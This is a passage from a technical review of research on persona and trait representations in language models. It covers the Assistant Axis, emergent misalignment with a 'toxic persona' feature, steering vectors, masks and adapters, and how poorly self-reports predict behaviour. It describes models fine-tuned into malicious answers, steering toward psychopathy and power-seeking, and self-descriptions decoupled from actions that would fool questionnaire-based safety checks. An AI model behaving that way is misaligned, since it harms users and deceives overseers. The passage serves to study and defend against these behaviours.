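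Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, were enough to account for 70% of the variation among roles. The first direction was nearly the same in all three models, with professional roles such as evaluator and consultant at one end and bards, ghosts and leviathans at the other. The models' ordinary assistant persona was almost at the professional end of this direction, but far from either extreme on the others.

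Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the ordinary assistant minus the average over all the role vectors. Steering a model away from the assistant end made it more likely to adopt another identity. When Qwen was told to act as an economist and then asked where it came from, it normally answered with the name of the company that built it. With steering, it answered that it had been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering produced mystical, theatrical prose in Llama and Gemma.

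The axis may exist before a model is trained to be an assistant. Lu and colleagues ran the same answers through the base version of Gemma, which has not had that training, and found nearly the same directions as in the assistant version. This evidence is limited, because the assistant version wrote the answers, and any competent model would have to represent the difference between text written as a consultant and text written as a ghost. In a second test, which gives better evidence, they added the axis to the activations of base models that were completing sentences such as "My job is to". The completions then described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious purpose.

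Ordinary conversation can also move a model along the axis. In simulated conversations, coding and editing kept the models near the assistant end, while talk about the user's emotional troubles or the model's own nature drew them away. In a separate test, the further a model was from the assistant end after its first answer, the more often it answered a harmful question next, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Distance alone doesn't determine behavior, however, since the angel and demon roles are about equally far from the assistant, but models gave more harmful answers as the demon.

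To keep models in character, Lu and colleagues use a rule they call activation capping. With $v$ as the axis scaled to length 1 and $\tau$ as the lowest permitted position on it,

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min\big(\langle h, v\rangle - \tau,\; 0\big)$$

If $\tau$ is 2, the rule adds 0.8 times the axis when the model's position is 1.2 and changes nothing when it is 3. Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that give the model a harmful persona to get round its safeguards. Scores for mathematics, general knowledge, instruction-following and emotional intelligence did not fall. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the cap by comparing many settings on these same tests, so the benefit would probably be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

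A few directions can separate the roles even if no small set of neurons does. Each direction has an entry for every number in the residual stream. The differences between characters are "low-dimensional" because a few directions describe them, but each difference can still be spread across all of these entries.

### The "toxic persona" in emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad output can make it misbehave in ways it wasn't directly trained to, which Betley and colleagues (2025) called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same result with bad advice on health, law or car maintenance. After training on incorrect car advice, a model asked for quick ways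 to make money suggested robbing a bank.

To find out what had changed inside the model, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features. Their search had four steps:

1. Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 44 questions, and record how active each feature is.
2. Keep the 1,000 features whose activity rose most.
3. Add each feature's direction to the original model's activations and measure how often it misbehaves.
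4. Keep the ten that cause the most misbehaviour while at least 90% of the answers remain coherent.

One of the ten stood out, and Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. It is most active on text by morally dubious characters and on prompts that ask a chatbot to adopt a persona without rules. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. The change in its activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the well-behaved ones that the researchers had trained.

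The search selects features for their power to cause misbehaviour, so it was likely to find some. Stronger evidence is that strengthening the same feature increases misbehaviour and suppressing it reduces misbehaviour, across models trained on different subjects. The feature's activation also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the models gave no misaligned answers on the test at that level.

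Wang and colleagues propose that GPT-4o had already learned to imitate villains from its pretraining text. In their account, fine-tuning on bad car advice strengthens the villain persona because a stronger persona makes such advice more probable, and the villain's other habits become more probable too. Re-training supports this explanation. Correct code reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment score to 0.1% in 35 steps of four examples each, and correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. It would be surprising for such brief training on an unrelated subject to work if fine-tuning had built a malicious character from nothing.

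The toxic persona feature controls only some kinds of misbehaviour, though. Adding it increased illegal suggestions but not factual errors, whereas adding a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. Each fine-tuned model had a mixture of misbehaviours that no single feature reproduced.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Adding a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

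### What a very small adapter implies about location

Fine-tuning can cause this shift through remarkably few numbers. Wang and colleagues recount that Turner and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment with an adapter of rank 1 on a single weight matrix. Such an adapter consists of two vectors, $u$ and $w$, and changes the matrix's output by

$$\Delta W x = (u\,w^\top)\,x = (w \cdot x)\,u$$

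A rank-1 adapter always changes the matrix's output along $u$, and the input determines only the size and sign of the change. The adapter is therefore a steering vector whose strength varies from token to token. On the last matrix of an MLP block in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, it would have 18,432 parameters, compared with about 59 million in the matrix itself.

The experiment shows that changing one matrix is enough to trigger misalignment, but not that misalignment is stored in that matrix. A short instruction in the prompt can also make a model talk like a villain, without containing what the model knows about villains. All of that knowledge could be in the later layers, which receive the adapter's output. The adapter also isn't small in the way a list of neurons is, because $u\,w^\top$ can change all 59 million weights in the matrix at once.

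The adapter's small size also doesn't prove that the persona was already in the model, because 18,432 numbers, like a learned mask, can hold enough information to describe a character. The better argument for an existing persona is that the training examples covered only one narrow subject, so the broad misbehaviour must have come from somewhere else. Training the same adapter in each layer in turn could show whether the choice of matrix matters. If it worked in most layers, the original location would have been convenient but not necessary.

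A direction can still have identifiable sources. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) made three misaligned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by training on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. For each version, they computed a misalignment direction from the difference between misaligned and aligned answers, as for a persona vector. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved its activations along the direction. Of the 368 heads they tested, three were among the five with the largest effect in all three versions, which would almost never happen by chance.

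They next replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model:

| Misaligned answers | Medicine | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing replaced | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Five random heads replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers, so they are a good control. The test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each, but the effects were large in the finance and sports versions, where five of several hundred heads account for much of the misalignment.

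Fine-tuning may have made the decisive change outside these heads. Their output also depends on the activations they receive, so replacing it blocks any effect that altered weights in earlier layers have through these heads. Haseeb and Tahir ranked only attention heads, so their result doesn't show how much the MLP blocks contribute.

### A steering vector as a bias term

So far, editing weights and steering activations have looked like different operations. For a constant vector the difference disappears. A linear layer computes $Wx + b$, where the fixed offset $b$ is called its bias. If someone adds $\alpha v$ to the output on every token, then

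$$(Wx + b) + \alpha v = Wx + (b + \alpha v)$$

The steered model is identical to one with a different bias. A developer could save $b + \alpha v$ in the model file, and a user who downloaded it would have no way of telling whether someone had steered the model or edited its parameters. If the layer has no bias, as in many recent models, the developer can add one. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, use this fact to write fine-tuning, adapters and steering as one formula:

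$$y = (W + m_1\,\Delta W)\,x + (b + m_2\,\Delta b)$$

Steering changes only $b$, and adapters change only $W$. Masks and some neuron edits fit the formula as well. A persona mask is a weight difference in which each entry either cancels a weight exactly or is zero. Zheng and colleagues' method adds a constant $\gamma s_i$ to each selected neuron, which then writes that amount of its output vector $r_i$ to the residual stream. The total change in a layer is

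$$\sum_{i \in \text{selected}} \gamma\, s_i\, r_i$$

Because this sum doesn't depend on the text, their edit to about 72 neurons is exactly equivalent to adding one steering vector per layer. The same experiment can therefore be described as evidence about a small subset of neurons or about a direction.

The remaining disagreement is about how concentrated the change is. Any change to a network's parameters is a direction, and it amounts to a subset only if most of its entries are close to zero. One could measure how much of a weight difference's squared length lies in the largest 1% of its entries by magnitude. If the entries followed a bell curve, the share would be about 8%. A share of 90% would be evidence for a subset.

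The equivalence fails for any edit that depends on the text, such as activation capping or the part of Deng and colleagues' method that silences neurons only when they are active. A change to $W$ also depends on the text, because its effect is $\Delta W x$. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* that fine-tuning an MLP block's last matrix changes only what the block adds to its input, whereas steering after the block acts on the sum of the input and the block's output. In their tests, which covered tasks rather than personality, replacing the constant vector with a small trained function of the activations came within 0.2–0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% as many parameters.

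Kunda and colleagues work out which constant vector best approximates a given weight difference. They calculate how fast a layer's activations change as the difference is scaled up from zero, then average this rate over many prompts to get a steering vector. Applied at one layer, these vectors produced the intended styles 46.4% of the time, against 27.4% for vectors computed from a difference in means. Adding the merged adapters in every layer produced them 79.9% of the time. The gap between the steering vectors and the adapters was widest for analogies, at 19.8% against 74.8%, perhaps because building an analogy depends on the question in a way that using bullet points doesn't. But the vectors were applied at one layer and the adapters at every layer, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from using a constant vector.

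### Comparing the interventions

The methods differ more clearly in practical respects. The sizes below are for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 at 16 bits per number:

| | What it changes | What it takes to compute | Size | How to undo it | Reported damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | Sets selected weights or neurons to zero | 128 texts, or training on about 20,000 examples | 0.9 GB for weights, 57 KB for neurons | Remove the mask | From 1–2 points on general tests to severe losses at high sparsity |
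| Neuron edit | Shifts the activations of selected neurons | Running the model on contrasting prompts | Kilobytes | Stop the edit | Average losses of 1 to 41 points in school mathematics |
| Weight difference | Adds a number to potentially every weight | Fine-tuning | Up to 16 GB, much less for an adapter | Subtract the difference | Little for one trait, more when several add up |
| Steering vector | Adds a fixed vector in one or more layers | Running the model on contrasting prompts, or training | 8 KB per layer | Stop adding it | Less coherent text at high strength |

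The results in the last column come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) compare fine-tuning, prompting and steering on similar criteria, and count reversibility as one of steering's main advantages. They also warn that a vector for one attribute may affect others. Sun, Baek and Kim found that instruction-following stayed stable when they added the weight difference for one trait, even at a scale of $\alpha = 2$, but declined when the scales of several traits added up to more than 2.

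Xu, Wu and colleagues provide the fairest direct comparison, because they applied each kind of edit to the same layer of the same model. One test asks the model to classify statements by psychopathic tendency, scored in percent. In the other, a judge model rates power-seeking from 0 to 4. Except for the difference in means, all the edits below used the same ordinary training objective:

| | Psychopathy, Gemma-2-9B | Power-seeking, Gemma-2-9B | Psychopathy, Qwen-2.5-7B | Power-seeking, Qwen-2.5-7B |
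|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 50 | 1.87 | 50 | 2.24 |
| Vector, difference in means | 53 | 2.95 | 55 | 3.17 |
| Vector, trained | 97 | 3.30 | 97 | 3.58 |
| Adapter | 100 | 3.41 | 99 | 3.05 |
| Fine-tuned weight matrix | 100 | 3.50 | 97 | 3.53 |

A trained vector of a few thousand numbers did about as well as retraining a matrix with tens of millions of weights. A vector computed as a difference in means, the method used to make persona vectors, barely changed the results of the psychopathy test. So when a persona vector fails, a better vector may still exist in the same layer.

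Xu, Wu and colleagues also varied the strength of each edit. As strength increased, the model's preference for the target behaviour rose steadily at first and then levelled off. Its ability to write a sensible, relevant answer was best near zero strength and declined as strength moved away from zero in either direction. The curves had much the same shape for vectors, adapters and retrained weights, though the comparison didn't include masks. Much of the damage may therefore depend on the strength of the edit, regardless of which of these three methods is used.

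## Recognising a trait, claiming it and acting on it

The trained vectors that raised scores on Xu, Wu and colleagues' psychopathy test changed how the models labelled statements, but those models may treat people no more callously than before. A set of neurons or a direction linked to a trait could serve any of three abilities:

- *Recognising* the trait, such as knowing that "likes to gamble" describes risk-taking and not kindness.
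- *Claiming* it, such as rating "I like to gamble" four out of five.
- *Acting* on it, such as placing a large bet.

People can recognise a trait, or claim to have it, without acting on it. An insurance clerk may recognise gamblers without being one, and someone who claims to be daring may bet very little. Most of the experiments so far measured claims or answers about hypothetical conduct. Ye and colleagues' MBTI scores come from a questionnaire, while PersonalityBench and most of the tests for value neurons consist of dilemmas in which the model describes what it would do.

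### Neurons for the concepts themselves

Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, looked for neurons that recognise the Big Five. They used the BFI-2, a questionnaire with 60 short statements, 12 for each trait. They told Llama-3-8B-Instruct that it was a classifier and asked it to name the trait each statement belongs to.

Half of the questionnaire's statements describe the opposite of the trait they measure, so "is outgoing, sociable" and "tends to be quiet" both count as extraversion statements. A neuron that responds to all 12 extraversion statements is therefore responding to the topic of sociability, whether the statement describes someone sociable or someone quiet.

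Linear probes could read the right trait from the activations about a fifth of the way through the network, and this was true of models from 2 to 8 billion parameters. To find individual neurons, Harada and Hamada sorted the 60 statements by how strongly each neuron responded at the last token, then computed the neuron's Average Precision for each trait:

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} \frac{\text{number of the trait's statements among the top } k}{k}$$

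Here $n$ is the number of statements for the trait, and the sum covers only the ranks $k$ at which one of those statements appears. If there were two extraversion statements and a neuron ranked them first and third, its score would be $(1/1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83$. Ranking them first and second would give a score of 1.

The most selective neurons were concentrated in layers 6–11 and 16–19. The lists for different traits overlapped far less than expected by chance, but the scoring rule makes low overlap likely. A neuron that ranks the extraversion statements highest must rank all the others lower, which lowers its score for the other four traits.

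For the intervention, Harada and Hamada took the 30% of neurons with the highest scores for a target trait and set each to the 99th percentile of its activations on that trait's statements. They also set the top 30% for the statement's true trait to a very low value. Each 30% is about 4,300 neurons in layer 16, or about 138,000 in the whole model. If the two sets overlap no more than chance, the combined edit overwrites more than half of the eligible MLP neurons.

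They counted how often the edit moved a statement to the target trait:

| Neurons edited | What they measured | Moved to the target trait |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 16 | The probe's reading in layer 16 | Over 80% for some traits |
| Layer 16 | The trait the model names | Almost never |
| All layers | The trait the model names | Up to about 50% |

The high success rate with the probe was almost guaranteed, because the edit gives nearly a third of the layer's neurons values typical of, say, an extraversion statement, and the probe was trained to recognise such activations from the same 60 statements. Editing the same layer hardly changed the model's answer. This result is more informative, as it suggests that a probe's reading can change greatly with little effect on the output.

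Even the edit across all layers worked unevenly. Extraversion was the easiest trait to induce. Edits meant to produce agreeableness or neuroticism often produced the answer "extraversion" instead, and those for conscientiousness and openness did little. Harada and Hamada suggest that the rest of the network counteracts the edit. They report no control in which a random 30% of neurons were edited, so some of the unintended "extraversion" answers may come from disrupting the network.

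The output task also only involves naming a trait. If every edit had worked, the model would have mislabelled "tends to be quiet" as a statement about agreeableness, which would not show whether the model itself had become more agreeable.

### Values with and without a prompt

Many searches for trait neurons begin by telling the model what sort of person to be, so some of the neurons they find might be involved in following instructions rather than in the trait. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* tests this for Schwartz's ten values. The researchers took 26,334 opening messages from real chatbot conversations and had models answer each one twice, once with no special instructions and once with a prompt to prioritise a particular value. A judge model sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. The researchers then computed a difference in means for each condition, as for a persona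 vector.

The result is an "intrinsic" vector $v_{\text{int}}$ and a "prompted" vector $v_{\text{pr}}$ for each value. To isolate what the prompted vector has of its own, the researchers subtract the part that lies along the intrinsic one:

$$v_{\text{pr}\perp} = v_{\text{pr}} - \frac{\langle v_{\text{pr}}, v_{\text{int}}\rangle}{\langle v_{\text{int}}, v_{\text{int}}\rangle}\, v_{\text{int}}$$

They then steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with all four vectors. The table gives the average rise in the target value over ten values and five languages:

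| | Questionnaire (6-point scale) | Free answers (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, shared part removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, shared part removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

Removing the shared part from the intrinsic vector eliminates most of its effect on the questionnaire, though removal also shortens the vector, which would weaken any steering. Without the shared part, the prompted vector keeps nearly three-quarters of its effect on the questionnaire but only half of its effect on free answers. So what prompting adds seems to matter most when the model rates itself.

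This ingredient is largely the same for every value. The differences between prompted and intrinsic vectors have an average cosine similarity of 0.48 across the ten values. Steering along their common direction made models more compliant with instructions in general, including instructions unrelated to the values, such as those about grammatical gender in a translation.

The shared part looks more like the value itself. When the researchers reduced the ten shared directions to two dimensions, similar values such as benevolence and universalism were near each other, roughly as in Schwartz's theory. The differences showed no such pattern. Amplifying neurons that write along the shared direction also tended to raise a value more than amplifying the other neurons did.

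For Deng and colleagues' personality neurons and Su and colleagues' value neurons, the problem is probably milder than it first appears. Both groups compare two prompted conditions, such as an extravert and an introvert, so general compliance should be about equal in both and mostly cancel out. Differences in the wording of the two descriptions don't cancel out, though. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, neurons for prompted values often responded to obvious keywords, such as "warning" or "threat" for security, while neurons for intrinsic values responded to situations. For example, the intrinsic achievement neurons reacted to personal projects and setbacks even where the text didn't mention achievement. One could check a list of extraversion neurons by repeating the search on answers written without any role, sorted by how extraverted they are, and counting how many of the same neurons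 turn up.

### Whether questionnaires predict conduct

The distinction between claiming a trait and acting on it would matter less if a model's self-ratings predicted its behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 instruction-tuned models questionnaires on the Big Five and self-control, followed by tasks adapted from psychology experiments. In the Columbia Card Task, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, gaining points for good cards and losing them for bad ones. To measure sycophancy, the researchers had each model answer a moral dilemma, then showed it the same dilemma with a user's opposing view. Other tasks tested for implicit bias and whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

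Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable strongly raised its self-rated agreeableness but had a weak and inconsistent effect on its sycophancy.

This design makes a link between self-ratings and behaviour hard to find. Han and colleagues ran each model 27 times with different system prompts, temperatures and random seeds, so they were testing whether a model takes more risks in the runs where it rates itself as bolder. This chance variation may be too small to predict risk-taking, even if models that rate themselves as bolder take more risks than other models.

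Comparisons between models haven't shown that questionnaires predict behaviour, however. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, compared 17 models on standard tests of sexism, racism and morality, and on everyday tasks such as writing reference letters and recommending neighbourhoods. The models' sexism and racism scores correlated with each other at 0.47, much as in people, but scores on either test were, if anything, lower for models that behaved worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, yet its letters for women emphasised warmth and community. The answers were also unstable. When Jung and colleagues reversed the order of the options on the sexism test, Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer only 19% of the time.

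Models' self-ratings can match their behaviour poorly even when the questionnaire is written for chatbots rather than humans. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things that chatbots do, such as adding disclaimers nobody requested, and had 151 people rate 2,500 samples of the models' behaviour. The average correlation between self-ratings and human ratings was only 0.09, although it was 0.40 for verbosity.

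Han and colleagues' group has since found conditions under which self-reports do predict behaviour. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, replaced broad traits with questions about specific intentions, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in this game. They tested 11 models, with the questions either in the same conversation as the task or in a separate one. The correlations between stated attitude or intention and behaviour were:

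| | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Big Five scores predicted almost nothing even in the same conversation. With sycophancy, the link between self-reports and behaviour seems to exist only because the model can see what it has just written. The negative figures mean that models were more biased when they had stated a stronger intention to avoid it. Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, still had a clearly positive overall correlation in separate conversations. Giving the models detailed personas made their self-reports more consistent but didn't restore the link to behaviour in any of the other nine.

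Questionnaire scores may partly measure something other than the traits being tested. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found that one component accounted for 47% of the variation in scores. They link it to how readily a model attributes inner experience to itself and, more strongly, to how socially desirable a statement is. An edit that makes a model less likely to claim feelings could therefore shift its scores on many traits, as probably happened when Sun, Baek and Kim subtracted weight differences.

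### The same edit tested on words and choices

A questionnaire prompt and a card-game prompt differ in many ways, any of which might explain why the answers disagree. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, partly avoided this problem by adding the same steering vector, at the same strength, in both settings. They used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two questionnaires, the card task and a similar game in which each pump of a balloon earns more but may burst it.

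They built their vectors from three kinds of material. Some came from descriptions of people, either risk-takers or Big Five profiles that never mention risk. Others came from instructions for the task, such as to turn over as many cards as possible. The rest came from the model's own choices, by comparing its activations on boards where it would turn over many cards with those where it would turn over few. The effects below are in standard deviations of the effect of random vectors, and an effect counts as clear if it exceeds 3.5:

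| Source of the vector | Clear effects on choices | Median effect on choices | Clear effects on self-ratings | Median effect on self-ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of people | 0 of 40 | 0.4–0.7 | 31 of 40 | 6.6–8.9 |
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 24 of 32 | 6.9–33.4 |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | Inconsistent | 1.8 |

Vectors derived from descriptions made the models call themselves risk-takers but didn't make them take risks, even when the vectors' strength was raised up to eightfold. Vectors derived from task instructions seemed to affect both how the models described themselves and what they chose, but much of the effect on choices came from cues about quantity, such as "as many as possible". When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the directions for such cues from the vector, 32% of the effect on choices remained.

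The vectors from the model's own choices don't capture a general taste for risk either. They kept only 7% of their effect when the researchers moved them between the card and balloon tasks. So none of the vectors behaves as we would expect the model's risk-taking trait to behave.

The directions for choices and for self-ratings were also nearly at right angles, which allowed Kocielnik and colleagues to combine them freely:

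$$v = (1-\beta)\,v_{\text{choices}} \pm \beta\, v_{\text{self-ratings}}$$

With a minus sign, self-descriptions and choices moved in opposite directions in 69–89% of cases, depending on the model. A model could describe itself as more cautious while turning over more cards, and a questionnaire would then mislead anyone using it as a safety check.

This is the most direct evidence against treating a model's self-description as a stand-in for its behaviour, though it covers one trait, fairly small models and single decisions. It is also relevant to Zheng and colleagues' personality neurons, because Kocielnik and colleagues made most of their description-based vectors in a similar way, from activations at the last token of contrasting prompts. Nobody has tested whether Zheng and colleagues' edits change a model's decisions.

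The search method also mattered in *Exploitation Without Deception* (Berg and Lulla, 2026), which steered Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with sparse-autoencoder features for narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. Features found by searching the labels for words like "narcissistic" raised the model's self-rated dark traits from 2.56 to 2.96 on a five-point scale but left its answers to 12 everyday scenarios unchanged. Features found by comparing full answers from a ruthless persona and a kind one raised the self-ratings to 3.31 and the scenario scores from 1.38 to 2.15. Answers about lying didn't change. The model only rated what it would do in each scenario, so the scenarios didn't test its conduct directly.

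### Removing the persona at each decision

A character's actions can fit its persona even when the persona has no influence, because the model would have done the same without it. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They stopped 40 short stories and television scripts partway through and let six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play the characters from there. At 3,846 points where a character made a choice with consequences, they ran the model again without the persona, keeping only the character's name, location and memories.

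A judge model placed each action on a scale of five steps: yield, hold, press, oppose and cross a line, for example by theft or threats. Without seeing the action, the judge also decided which steps the persona called for. If $I$ is that set, $y$ the action with the persona and $y^0$ the action without it, then

$$\text{adherence} = \Pr[y \in I], \qquad \text{efficacy} = \Pr[y \in I,\; y^0 \neq y]$$

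Adherence was between 0.80 and 0.86 for the six models, but efficacy was only 0.07 to 0.18. Gemini 3.7 Flash acted within its persona's range in 83 of every 100 decisions, but in 76 of those 83, its action was at the same step without the persona.

The characters still remembered their personas. Zhang and colleagues interviewed them during the story, and the decision-level results cover only characters who passed. Average scores for knowledge, relationships and traits were between 87 and 96 out of 100, but a character's trait score barely predicted how much the persona affected its choices (correlations ranged from −0.22 to 0.09). One character affirmed in every interview that she put her own supremacy above morality, then backed down when her persona called for force, just as the model did without the persona.

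The table gives the percentage of decisions at which the action was exactly the step the persona called for:

| Persona calls for | With persona | Without persona |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 67 | 59 |
| Hold | 69 | 66 |
| Press | 86 | 80 |
| Oppose | 85 | 70 |
| Cross a line | 80 | 66 |

The persona had the largest effect when it called for confrontation, but the models also held back most in those cases. When the persona called for crossing a line, the character did something milder 20% of the time. The stories tended to stall as a result. Only 7 of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved, whereas 39 of the 40 original stories resolved their central tension.

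Efficacy may understate a persona's effect. Two very different actions can fall on the same step, and the model without a persona can still infer some of the personality from how the character behaved in earlier scenes. Random variation can make efficacy overstate the effect, since two runs of the same prompt may end up at different steps.

These experiments used prompts, but the comparison would work just as well for masks. Ye and colleagues' scores on RoleAgentBench correspond to adherence, but the efficacy of their masks is unknown without a result for the unmasked, unprompted model.

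### Tests that would tie a subset to behaviour

For some traits, the text a chatbot writes is itself the behaviour. A model that flatters a user has been sycophantic, whatever it claims in a questionnaire, so Liu and colleagues' count of corrected false premises directly tests their neurons. A chatty answer is also a fair sample of extraversion in conversation. The difference between what a model writes and what it does matters more for traits such as power-seeking, greed and risk-taking, where the concern is how it would act if given money, tools or authority.

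For those traits, researchers need to test the model with a choice they can score without asking it about itself. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) records how much money a model shares and whether it cooperates with a partner, alongside a judge's rating of the trait and the position of the model's activations along the persona vector. Researchers could test Ye and colleagues' wealth-seeking mask in the same way. There is some reason to expect an effect, because in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, steering Qwen2.5-7B towards power increased power-seeking on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games, and steering it towards benevolence reduced power-seeking.

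A single game isn't enough to show that an edit changed a trait, since the edit might only change how many cards a model turns over. Researchers should identify the neurons using one kind of material, then check that editing them affects at least two tasks that share neither its vocabulary nor its format. They also need to measure behaviour other than the trait they are trying to change. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes five vectors for an AI agent's habits, including persistence and deference to the user. All five mainly made the agent act more on its own. The persistence vector raised autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations and persistence by only 0.52, so a test of persistence alone would have missed the larger effect.

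To test whether the subset is necessary, researchers should start with a behaviour the model shows without a persona prompt. They would need to switch the subset off, compare the effect with that of switching off equally active random neurons, and check that the model can still recognise the trait in other people's behaviour. If a model stopped taking risks but could still explain what a gamble is, the neurons would be tied to acting on the trait and not just to the concept.

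## Whether the located parts are modules

A word processor's spell-checker is a module. If a programmer deletes it, the program stops marking misspelt words but can still print. The same code checks letters, tables and footnotes, and two programmers who looked for it separately would end up at the same files. A trait would be a module of a language model in this sense if some part of the network passed three tests:

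- *Removal*: switching the part off harms the trait and little else.
- *Reuse*: the same part is at work wherever the trait shows, whether the conversation is about money or sport.
- *Agreement*: independent search methods find the same part.

The removal test combines necessity and selectivity. Sufficiency isn't on the list, because a large enough subset can be sufficient for almost anything.

### A network that learned addition twice

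The first two tests go back to *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, in which Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) defined modules by their function and looked for them with learned weight masks. They trained a network on a whole task, froze its weights, and learned a mask for one part of the task. Each weight had a probability of staying on, and a penalty lowered that probability unless the subtask needed the weight. Unlike Kim and colleagues' persona masks, these masks could be any size.

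In one experiment, a small feed-forward network had to work out two sums, $a+b$ and $c+d$, keeping only the last two digits of each. The sums had separate inputs and outputs. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Weights switched on | First sum | Second sum |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 |
| Only the first sum's mask | 100 | 1 |
| All except the first sum's mask | 20 | 94 |
| Only the second sum's mask | 1 | 100 |
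| All except the second sum's mask | 92 | 21 |

Both masks do fairly well on the removal test, since deleting the weights for one sum ruins the network's performance on that sum and has little effect on the other. But the masks shared few weights. The network had learned addition separately for each sum, so neither set of weights passes the reuse test.

When a network had to either add or multiply the same two numbers, the masks for the two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in the middle. Overall, sharing depended more on where the numbers entered and left the network than on whether the operation was the same. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because the weights would have to carry data to a shared part without changing how the data are represented.

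A language model processes all text through the same layers, which should encourage it to use the same weights for a trait across topics. Even so, extraversion about sport and extraversion about money could depend on partly separate weights, and Wei and colleagues' topic lists are slight evidence that they do. Csordás and colleagues found something similar in a small transformer that translated commands such as "jump twice" into moves. They learned masks from a subset of commands that covered all the rules, but the masked network failed on other combinations. It had apparently learned some combinations separately instead of applying a general rule.

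### The same tests on language models

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran similar tests on five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They looked for circuits, meaning the parts of a network that cause a particular behaviour, in six tasks such as addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they kept the 10% of units with the most influence on the answer. The task's circuit consisted of the units that made the cut in at least half the examples. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units, and once with single neurons:

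| | Heads and blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a typical example's units that belong to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when the task's own circuit is off, compared with other tasks' circuits | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Jaccard overlap between two search methods on the same task | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Switching off the neurons found for one task hurts that task more than the others, but few of the same neurons matter from one example to the next. Heads and blocks recur in most examples, but switching off one task's circuit hurts the other tasks about as much. The two search methods agreed only partly, both on neurons and on heads and blocks. Their overlap of 0.16 on neurons is well above chance for such small sets, but most of the neurons found by either method were not found by the other.

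These tasks have right answers, so traits may be organised differently. But if traits follow the same pattern, a list of extraversion neurons averaged over thousands of answers will include only a small part of what makes any single answer extraverted. Sparse autoencoder features didn't solve this problem in Gemma-2-2B, where they were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

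Other evidence on reuse is mixed. According to the review in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), related tasks, such as continuing different kinds of sequences, often share parts of a network, but a network sometimes also runs several imperfect copies of one algorithm side by side.

### Why a successful edit doesn't prove location

Most studies of trait neurons support their choice of neurons by editing them and showing that the trait changes. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this reasoning on factual knowledge in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model.

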